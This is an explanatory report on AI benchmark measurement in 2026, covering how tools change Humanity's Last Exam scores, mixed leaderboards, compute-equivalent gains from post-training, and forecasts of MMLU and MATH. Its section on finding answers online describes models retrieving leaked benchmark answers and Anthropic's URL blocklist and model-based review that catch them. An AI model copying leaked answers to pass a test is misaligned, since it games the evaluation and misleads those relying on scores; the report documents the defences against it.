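A model's thinking can only draw on what its weights already hold, but tools supply outside information, such as the result of a calculation or a fact the model never learned. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools have added between 4 and 17 points to recent models' scores.

### A tool-assisted answer, step by step

A language model only produces text, so a separate program, often called a harness, has to run the searches and the code. OpenAI trained a model to work this way in 2021 (WebGPT), and Meta did the same in 2023 (Toolformer). The usual cycle is:

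1. The prompt lists the available tools and the format for calling each one.
2. The model thinks about the question. When it needs something, it writes a request in that format, such as a search query or a few lines of code.
3. The harness spots the request, pauses the model and carries the request out.
4. The harness adds the result to the text so far.
5. The model continues from there, and either makes another request or gives its final answer.

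To answer the question about the small bone in a hummingbird's tail, a model might search for "hummingbird tail bone tendon" and get general pages about bird skeletons. One of them might mention that anatomists call a bone inside a tendon a sesamoid. A second search with that word could turn up a paper on tail muscles, which the model could open and read to find the number of tendons. None of this changes the model's weights, so the model would have to look up the number again next time.

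Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, on Humanity's Last Exam, the model could search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that called the other tools. Anthropic capped the whole process at one million tokens, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers.

### What each tool supplies

| Tool | What it supplies | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
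| Calculator | Exact arithmetic | Work out which calculation to make |
| Code execution | Exact results of long procedures | Turn the problem into a correct program |
| Fixed store of documents | Facts, up to the day someone built the store | Ask for the right document and interpret it |
| Live web search | Rare and recent facts, and sometimes the benchmark's own answers | Find the right page and judge whether to trust it |

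A calculator mostly does work that a model could do by thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Even so, the rules for forecasts of scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, didn't allow one. Running code lets a model do much more. Suppose a question asks how many of the first 10,000 prime numbers have digits that add up to another prime. A model working in text would have to write out thousands of sums and would probably make a mistake, while a program of a few lines gets the answer in under a second. But neither tool supplies facts about subjects like birds or medieval law.

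The strongest models had already encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a fixed store, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, would mainly help them when they fail to recall a fact. A small model would also get facts it had never encoded.

Live search can find facts that appear in only one specialist paper, the kind a model is least likely to learn in pretraining. It can also find material published after the training data ends. But the web changes daily, so nobody can repeat a test under exactly the same conditions.

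Opus 5's gain from tools on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes more from access to facts than from better calculation. In Anthropic's results, tools added 8.4 points on that exam, a net gain on about a fifth of the questions the model had missed. On ArxivMath, a set of 49 problems from recent research papers, tools raised the score from 90.8% to 91.3%. Anthropic ran each problem four times, so this is one more correct answer in 196 attempts, or one of the 18 the model had got wrong. Those 18 wrong answers are too few to be sure that facts matter more than calculation.

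### Scores with and without tools

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 56.3% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with them. The table below compares Opus 5 with ten other models that have both scores.

Most of the other figures come from sites that copied them from developers' announcements. R&D World (2026) copied scores for several models released by June, and Vellum, a software company, copied those from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.1. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* and Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collect tool-assisted scores from many developers. Zoom, the video-conferencing company, also lists a system of its own. For three models, the score without tools comes from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. The directory doesn't indicate whether those runs used tools, but they almost certainly didn't, because each score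 is at least seven points below the same model's tool-assisted score in Zoom's table.

| Model | Reported | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | There's An AI For That, Zoom |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | R&D World |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apr 2026 | 42.8 | 50.4 | 7.6 | There's An AI For That, Zoom |
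| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 | There's An AI For That, Zoom |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Aug 2026 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 | LLM Reference |
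| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Aug 2026 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | LLM Reference |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | Vellum |

Two other models from autumn 2026 have tool-assisted scores. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model 57.2%. That is well below Fable 5.1's score, even though OpenAI reports a higher score for Astra than for Fable 5.1 on research mathematics. The highest score on LLM Reference's list is 70.0%, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in October for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

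Models that score lowest without tools tend to gain the most from them. This may be because the questions that are easiest to look up are also the ones a strong model can already answer from memory. That doesn't fully explain the pattern, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 score within about a point of each other without tools, but DeepSeek's model gains 6.5 points more with them. Either it is much better at using tools or DeepSeek tested it under easier conditions.

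Safeguards affect the scores too. According to R&D World, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but when a safety filter flags a question, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (deeplearning.ai) reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam in Artificial Analysis' tests. Anthropic's July figures for Fable 5 are 56.5% without tools and 63.9% with them, which are 2.5 and 0.6 points below those for Mythos 5. The filter probably explains most of that difference.

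Independent tests by Artificial Analysis in August 2026 support Anthropic's scores without tools. Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, scored 55.5%, and Opus 5 scored 54.9%. Both results are within about a point and a half of Anthropic's scores without tools and more than eight points below its scores with them, so Artificial Analysis probably didn't allow tools.

### How the two records moved in 2026

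The tool-assisted record rose quickly at first. Zoom's table lists OpenAI's Deep Research at 26.6% in February 2025 and Zoom's own system at 53.0% by the end of that year. In February 2026 the company Poetiq reported 55.0%. Neither Zoom nor Poetiq is known for training large models, so for a short time companies could take this record with a better answering procedure alone. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 58.7% in March, and Mythos Preview reached 64.7% in April.

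After that, the tool-assisted record hardly changed for six months, while the closed-book record kept rising. The table gives the highest scores among the models covered here.

| Month | Closed-book record | Tool-assisted record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 56.8 (Mythos Preview) | 64.7 (Mythos Preview) | 7.9 |
| June 2026 | 59.0 (Mythos 5) | 64.7 (Mythos Preview) | 5.7 |
| September 2026 | 60.9 (Fable 5.1) | 65.0 (Fable 5.1) | 4.1 |
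| October 2026 | 60.9 (Fable 5.1) | 70.0 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 9.1 |

The gap was closing until Kimi K3.1 Pro more than doubled it, but one result from one developer isn't enough to show that the trend has reversed. LLM Reference doesn't record which harness Moonshot used, and the comparison lacks a closed-book score for the model. That score could be higher than 60.9%, but this would be surprising because Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro only 46 on its general index in October, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

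A fairer comparison uses models from one developer at one time. In the September figures that Vellum reproduced, tools added 7.0 points to Opus 5, 6.0 to Fable 5 and 4.1 to Fable 5.1. Models that scored higher without tools gained less from them. If this continues, the gap between scores with and without tools should shrink for each developer's best model. Some questions may also have wrong or disputed reference answers, which would limit both scores at about the same level.

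### Why mixed leaderboards mislead

In the ranking by There's An AI For That, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was first with 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 46.9%. But Zoom's table shows that Kimi got its 54.0% with tools and that Opus 4.7 scored 54.7% with tools, so Opus is slightly ahead under similar conditions. The same ranking has Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 44.4%, but Grok's score matches its result with tools in Zoom's table, where Gemini is seven points ahead.

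Leaderboards also mix scores from different sets of questions. Many developers leave out the 342 questions with images, which raises some models' scores far more than others'. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full set and 50.7% on the text-only set. If both scores come from the same run, it got about 1,110 of all 2,500 questions right, including about 1,094 of the 2,158 text questions. That leaves about 16 of the image questions, or 5%. Kimi K2.6 scored 54.0% on the full set and 55.5% on text alone, so by the same arithmetic it got about 45% of the image questions right.

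Leaderboard labels don't always match the question set behind the scores. Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* lists Kimi K2.5 at 50.2%, but Zoom's table gives that as its score on the full set and 51.8% as its text-only score. Wizwand's figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also match full-set scores, while the leader's figure is a text-only score.

The number of versions of Humanity's Last Exam is growing. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original in its index with HLE-Diamond, a "refined" set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy evaluation. Another of the company's indexes uses HLE-MultiChoice, which keeps only the multiple-choice questions without images and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable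 5.2 (max)* lists HLE-Diamond among the tests behind that November model's index score. A result on HLE-Diamond can't extend a record on the original 2,500 questions.

Scores can also depend on the effort setting, which controls how long a model thinks about each question. Most developers offer several settings, and the difference at the top can be small. Artificial Analysis measured 54.9% for Opus 5 at maximum effort and 54.4% one step below. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, while Anthropic's standard procedure for Opus 5 is to use maximum effort and average five trials. Taking the best of several noisy results raises a score slightly, even if the settings make no real difference.

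Parallel attempts have a much larger effect. Several developers offer a mode that uses far more computation on each question, usually by running several attempts side by side and combining them. All the scores here are tool-assisted and come from Zoom's table.

| Model | Standard mode | Heavier mode | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.1 | 58.7 | 6.6 |
| Muse Spark | 50.4 | 58.4 | 8.0 |
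| GPT-5.5 | 52.2 | 57.2 | 5.0 |

These gains are about as large as those that many models get from tools. The heavier modes may differ from the standard ones in other ways, but Anthropic has measured the effect of extra agents on a single model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, a team of ten copies of Opus 5 scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best result with one copy. That test leaves little room for improvement, so the same team might gain more on a harder one.

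Token limits also vary. Opus 5 and Mythos Preview both scored 64.7% with tools, but Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens, according to its system card, three times the limit for Opus 5. The harness also summarised Mythos Preview's work every 50,000 tokens to keep it within the context window. Opus 5 matched its score without this help and with a lower token limit, which is a real gain in efficiency.

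Even a single developer's score for the same model can change. In July, Anthropic reported 64.7% with tools for Opus 5, but the table from its September launch lists 63.6%, which OpenAI also uses. In the July figures, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 0.2 points without tools and trailed by 0.8 with them. In the September figures, Fable 5 was slightly ahead on both. A change in ranking that depends on less than a point therefore means little.

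DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and Claude Opus 4.8 change places by a wider margin. Without tools, Opus 4.8 leads by 7.1 points, 49.8% to 42.7%. With tools, DeepSeek's model leads by 2.1 points, 60.0% to 57.9%. Opus 4.8 therefore seems to know more, but DeepSeek's model might be the better choice for answering hard questions with tools. The latter conclusion is less certain because DeepSeek doesn't say which tools its model had, and the two developers may have taken different precautions against leaked answers.

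### Finding the answers online

Most of the questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam were published so that anyone could use the test. Copies have since spread to other sites, and papers and blog posts discuss particular questions. A model with a search engine can find one of these pages, deliberately or not, and copy the answer.

Anthropic uses two defences. The first is a list of more than 50 forbidden patterns. The harness removes the slashes from each page's address, converts it to lower case and blocks the page if the result contains any of the patterns. The list covers the benchmark's official site and the whole of Hugging Face, where developers share datasets. It also includes homework sites such as Course Hero, individual papers, a Hacker News discussion, two posts on X and an address on the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic presumably added many of these after catching a model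 using them.

An address filter can't block a copy of the benchmark on a site that nobody has noticed yet. For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocks any page whose text contains the benchmark's name, but it describes no such rule for Humanity's Last Exam. As a second defence, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 read the record of every run and flag those in which the tested model seems to have retrieved an answer from a page about the benchmark. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong, even if the model could have answered without help.

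In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) improved its detection of such cases and found three more in its results for Claude Opus 4.6. It lowered the model's tool-assisted score from 53.1% to 53.0%, as three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points. This small correction covers only the cases that the first round of checks missed. It doesn't show how high the score would have been with no blocking, which is the relevant comparison for a developer that takes no precautions.

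Leaks could explain Opus 5's whole gain from tools only if the model had found about 210 answers on pages that both the filter and the review missed. That seems unlikely after so much checking. Other developers' gains are harder to judge. According to LLM Reference, Meta's list for Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 62.1%, has only four sites. Zoom puts a badge beside systems whose developers mention some filtering, but warns that the badge doesn't guarantee good filtering and that blocking Hugging Face alone is not enough. Grok 4 and the original DeepSeek-V4-Pro have no badge.

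Contamination can still affect closed-book scores. The training data for Opus 5 runs to May 2026, more than a year after the benchmark came out, so it could include pages with answers unless Anthropic removed them. Keeping the questions or answers secret is the surest protection, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on such tests.

### Does a search-assisted score measure knowledge?

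Phan and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer quickly by searching. Artificial Analysis describes them as "Google-proof" and as requiring "genuine understanding rather than information retrieval". On this view, the test should show what a model knows and how well it reasons with that knowledge, which is harder to measure if the model can search. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, excludes tools from its official leaderboard. Excluding them also keeps a model's score from depending partly on somebody else's search engine.

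Zoom objects to leaderboards without tools, which it says leave people confused about the true state of the art. It wants to measure the best that any complete system can do. There is a good case for that, since people who use AI for research normally let it search, and human experts look things up too. A system that finds the right paper and draws the right conclusion from it has done something useful, whether or not the fact was already in its weights.

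The scores don't fully support either side's view of the questions. If the questions were completely Google-proof, live search should add very little, but it seems to account for much of the 8.4 points that Opus 5 gained. However, the organisers ruled out only quick searches, and a model that can use a million tokens on one question is searching at length.

Background knowledge is also still necessary when search is available. On GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. The non-experts can find pages on the subject but often can't tell which ones matter or what follows from them. Models with tools probably have the same difficulty, since Opus 5 got more than a third of Humanity's Last Exam wrong with web access.

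The closed-book score is the better measure of how much a model has learned. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scored 17 points higher when its developer switched on the tools, but the model hadn't learned any more facts. The tool-assisted score is a better guide to what someone can get done with the system, but it is harder to compare over time, because the same model could score higher next year as people publish more pages about the benchmark.

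## Measuring every gain in training compute

A percentage point represents different amounts of progress on different benchmarks. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 raised the score by 24 points on SimpleQA but by less than four on the multilingual version of MMLU. So although tools added 8.4 points to Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam and fine-tuning added 5.9 points to PaLM on MMLU, those figures don't show that tools are worth more than fine-tuning.

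Even gains on the same test don't simply add together. GPT-3 scored 37.7% on MMLU with the question alone, 43.9% with five examples and 53.9% after fine-tuning. Adding both gains to the lowest score gives 60.1% for a fine-tuned model that also gets examples. The real figure would probably be lower, because both methods work partly by making the model more familiar with the task.

### Converting points into compute

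Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translate gains on different tests into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C*, using the best balance of parameters and text, and measure its score *p*.
2. Apply the technique to a model with the same training compute and measure the new score *p\**.
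3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model would need to score *p\** without the technique, again with the best balance.
4. Divide the two. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have, and a gain of 1 means it didn't help at all. If two techniques were fully independent, their gains would multiply, so gains of 5 and 4 would combine to give 20.

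The third step is the hardest, because nobody trains a second, much larger model just to find *C′*. Researchers have to compare models in whatever sizes a developer released.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3 on MMLU

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which makes the family convenient for this purpose. On the MMLU leaderboard, the version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 43.2% after fine-tuning. The version with 175 billion scored 43.9% with five examples and no fine-tuning. By the usual rule of thumb, their training compute was:

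- 6.7 billion parameters: 6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations
- 175 billion parameters: 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

The token counts cancel, so the compute ratio is 175/6.7, or about 26. The small model scored 0.7 points below the large one, so fine-tuning was equivalent to slightly less than a 26-fold increase in compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results imply a similar figure, since practice cut the compute that older models needed to beat chance on MMLU by a factor of 23. But both calculations concern the point where models start to beat chance, and a model at that point can gain unusually much from practice. The small GPT-3 had almost exactly the compute at which a model without practice gets there.

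The answer is very different for the large GPT-3, which fine-tuning raised from 43.9% to 53.9%. Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters, was trained on the same number of tokens, and scored 60.0% without fine-tuning. By this comparison, fine-tuning was equivalent to less than a 1.6-fold increase in compute. The comparison understates the benefit of fine-tuning because Gopher also had different training data and a newer design, but OpenAI never released a larger GPT-3 that would allow a fairer one.

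The gain also depends on the baseline. With no examples, the large GPT-3 scores 37.7%, below the small fine-tuned model, so the gain becomes more than 26. The figure of 26 comes from one small model from 2020, so it isn't a good estimate of the value of fine-tuning in general, especially for current models, which have already had plenty of similar training.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from each technique using scores from other teams' papers, and ran no experiments of their own. They also estimated the one-time compute needed for any fine-tuning and the extra compute needed for each answer. Most of the techniques improved scores as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and many as much as increasing it more than 20 times. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

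| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Running cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on factual questions, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | About 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5–50 |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on some tests; 1.2 on MMLU with later models | None | Up to 10 |
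| InstructGPT | None on many tests; over 3,900 on following instructions | 0.3% | 1 |
| Minerva | About 5 on MMLU's science and maths subjects; 1,700 on MATH | 10% | 1 |

Toolformer, Meta's tool-using model, beat GPT-3 on factual questions with about a twentieth of the training compute. The two models come from different families, so differences in design and training data may account for part of the gain. On another set of question-answering tests, the estimated gain was equivalent to only a 7-fold increase in training compute.

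The WebGPT figure measures the gain from extra demonstrations for a model that could already browse, not the gain from the browser itself. OpenAI taught GPT-3 to browse from about 6,200 recorded demonstrations. Giving the model eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than a roughly 13-fold increase in size, from 13 to 175 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a small GPT-3 gained more from a browser and a way of picking the best of several answers than it would have from a 220-fold increase in compute.

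The evidence for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM. Writing out the steps improved the 62-billion-parameter version's results on two sets of maths problems by more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters would have, so the gain was put at about 9 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues then repeated the calculation with newer models, which had probably been trained on more text for their size, and most of the gains were below 2. The estimate of 1.2 for MMLU agrees with the later finding by Sprague and colleagues that chain of thought helped mainly with calculation.

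InstructGPT is GPT-3 after instruction tuning and further training on people's preferences between answers. Its gain of 3,900 is based on how often human judges preferred its answers, which is what the training rewarded. On many standard language tests, it scored no better than GPT-3.

Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers and web pages with the mathematical notation intact. Adding a majority vote raised the estimate from 5 to 12 on MMLU's science and maths subjects, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH, which Davidson and colleagues themselves consider implausible.

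The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarizes all this in one sentence, which describes the typical benefit as equivalent to about five times the pretraining resources. That figure is lower than the one in the survey's own summary, and it doesn't show the range, which runs from no gain to factors in the thousands.

### Why the same numbers keep appearing

The figures 9, 26, 67 and 130 recur in the survey because they are ratios between the sizes of models that Google and OpenAI released. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a technique that lets a smaller PaLM model beat a larger one gets an estimated gain of about 9 or 67 times. The true gain could be much higher if the smaller model wins easily, so many of the estimates are lower bounds.

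Other choices push the figures up. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they could find for each benchmark. The inventors of a technique also tend to publish results on tests where it does well, and to compare it with a larger model when the comparison is favorable. Sometimes the larger model also scored low for the compute used to train it. Google trained all sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which gave the largest only about 1.4 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more tokens with the same compute would have scored higher and been harder to match.

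The gain from a technique can also change with model size. It then matters whether one measures the extra compute a plain model would need to catch up, as Davidson and colleagues do, or the compute an improved model could save while keeping the old score. These two measures agree only if the technique shifts the whole curve of score against compute sideways without changing its shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both as less compute for the same ability and as more ability for the same compute.

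### How a flat curve inflates the multiplier

The slope of the scaling curve affects the result even more. Suppose that, near a model's current score, each tenfold increase in training compute adds *b* points. A technique that adds *g* points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

*C′*/*C* = 10^(*g*/*b*)

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points (*b* = 10), a technique that adds three points has a gain of 2. If it adds only one point (*b* = 1), the same technique has a gain of 1,000, because extra compute is less useful, not because the technique is better.

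This happens on any benchmark that is close to saturation. Take an invented test on which no model can score above 92%, because the remaining questions have wrong reference answers. A plain model scores 60%, and each tenfold increase in compute halves its distance from 92%, so its score goes to 76%, 84%, 88% and so on. A technique that always adds two points would then have these gains:

| Score without the technique | Score with it | Compute-equivalent gain |
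|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 1.2 |
| 76 | 78 | 1.6 |
| 84 | 86 | 2.6 |
| 88 | 90 | 10 |
| 89.5 | 91.5 | 210 |
| 90 | 92 | Infinite |

Current MMLU scores are in the lower half of a table like this, so a compute-equivalent gain on MMLU now provides very little information. The curve is also flat at the other end, where small models all score near chance.

A curve can even slope the wrong way. On one set of algebra problems in the survey, the larger of two plain models scored lower than the smaller one. Under the formula, a higher score therefore implied a smaller model, so chain of thought got a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

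### SaferAI's forecast

If techniques keep appearing and their gains combine, an existing model should become more capable every year without new pretraining. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a draft published in March 2024. It was part of work on risk assessment for SaferAI, which wanted to know how dangerous an openly released or stolen model might become.

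They started with the survey's figures, added some of their own, and adjusted each one to an "average task". For example, they cut WebGPT's gain of about 20 on question answering to 8 because browsing helps less with other work. To account for overlap between techniques, they raised each new technique's gain to a guessed power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it into the total. Toolformer had a gain of 7 and a power of 0.3, so it multiplied the total for tools by 7^0.3 ≈ 1.8, from 9 to 16.

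To combine the five kinds of technique, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and used

total = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

where *M* is another guess, which they set at 0.6. By October 2023 the five totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, and the formula turns these into a combined gain of about 45,000. With *M* = 0.3 the result is about 1,200, and with *M* = 0.8 it is about 2.4 million. Lifland and colleagues considered that whole range defensible. Their trend line rose about tenfold a year, but the choice of *M* moved it anywhere between fourfold and fortyfold.

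They cautioned against taking the number too seriously, because the average task has no clear definition and they knew of few experiments on how techniques combine. They also suspected that techniques like these could improve a model's memory for facts only somewhat, which would make it harder to apply the trend to a knowledge benchmark. They recommended that future work test combinations directly and forecast raw scores rather than multipliers.

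A later experiment on pretraining methods confirms that overlap can be large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements to small language models one at a time and then all together. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only a factor of 7.9.

### Reasoning training or longer answers?

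Reasoning models are a better test case than most of the techniques in the survey, because models with and without the new training have taken the same tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models against their pretraining compute, then uses it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three science and maths tests and several pairs of models, the estimates centred on roughly 10 times as much but ranged from 1 to 100 times.

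The gain was probably smaller for factual recall. On SimpleQA, o1 scored about 9 points higher than GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used, but if GPT-4.5 used 10 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, then o1's improvement is equivalent to using only about 2 to 3.5 times as much compute. This also assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o's base model.

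Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with thinking on or off, and assumed that this model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The two effects were about equal, so a total gain of 10 would come from a factor of about 3 for each, multiplied together.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord uses the same data but divides the gains differently between training and inference. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as its predecessor, so Epoch AI had credited some of the benefit of longer answers to training. Ord instead estimated what the newer model would score if it wrote no more than the older one. The gains below are in percentage points.

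| Test | Training, at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction is a good one, but the share of the gain credited to each change still depends on which is counted first. Ord adds the training first and the extra length second. If the older model wrote thirty times as much without any new training, it would probably gain little, since, as Ord points out, training teaches a model to use such long chains productively. Counting the extra length first would therefore give nearly all the credit to training. Neither order is wrong, because most of the gain needs both changes.

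The two sides also disagree about how much further spending would help. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published charts that scaling up reinforcement learning 10,000-fold helps only as much as scaling up answer-time compute 100-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate experiment, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a gain that needs very long answers today may soon be cheap.

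### Estimates of yearly progress

Other researchers have estimated how much the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects four such estimates, which mainly reflect pretraining. Their central values are factors of 3, 3, 6 and 16 a year, with wide, overlapping error bars. The paper found much less evidence on post-training: the 2023 survey, the one-off, roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models, and an informal, unexplained figure of 3 a year from Anthropic. Its best guess for pretraining and post-training combined is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

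In one of its examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores far higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with the same training compute. That works out to an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year, or between 32 and about 3,100 times over five years. The improvement can't be credited to pretraining alone, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and has very likely had much more practice with multiple-choice questions.

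MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a higher rate, 16 to 60 times per year. It measures how quickly developers can match an ability that others have already reached, which may be easier than reaching it first.

Some of the estimates agree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the necessary pretraining compute halves every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. It finds that the cost of running models falls at a similar rate, after excluding the effect of falling hardware prices. But the running-cost figure comes from two benchmarks and a small set of open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that such matching rates are largely a coincidence, because running costs fall mostly through distilling ever-better large models into small ones.

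Gundlach and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a yearly rate may not exist independently of compute. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100. They found that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, over its predecessor grows with compute. They extrapolate that 88% of the gains they can explain, measured in logarithms, come from the switch to Transformers and the rebalancing of model size and training text that produced Chinchilla. If so, much of the apparently steady progress comes from two old ideas that help more as compute grows. However, the extrapolation covers a wide range, from at most about 10¹⁸ operations to 10²³.

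The disagreement looks smaller when we convert the rates into shares of total progress. If software improves efficiency *s*-fold a year while training compute grows *c*-fold, software's share is log *s* / (log *s* + log *c*). Gundlach and colleagues cite compute growth of 4.1 times a year. A software rate of 3 then gives a share of 44%, and a rate of 10 gives 62%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists informal estimates of 35%, about 50% and 55%. So a forecaster can be fairly confident that better methods and more compute both matter a lot, but much less sure how much of the gain from methods comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

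There may be no single way to divide the gains between pretraining and post-training, because the two stages depend on each other. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that base models with more pretraining compute sometimes score lower than those with less, but that the best scores after post-training rise much more consistently with compute. Some of what pretraining adds seems to show up only after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tests how the stages interact using chess puzzles, where researchers can control every stage. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes with 11 compute budgets, then fine-tuned them on worked solutions. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining still scored higher after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions also let the larger models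 find a broader set of correct answers than fine-tuning on the moves alone.

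## How forecasts of MMLU and MATH scores turned out

Forecasters have predicted record scores on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, in enough detail for anyone to check their reasons as well as their numbers. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests that takes much more reasoning than recall. The computer science students its creators tested scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model of early 2021 scored 6.9%.

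### The 2021 forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create MMLU and MATH, commissioned forecasts of the record score on each as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years.

For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, where the result was 50.3%, and 57.1% on MMLU, where it was 67.5%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecast distributions. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the Hypermind group had considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

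Hypermind's interface contributed to the errors by limiting how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later worked on the SaferAI forecast, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was fairly sure that MATH would still have surprised him. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, and their tool didn't have this limit. The 2022 score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

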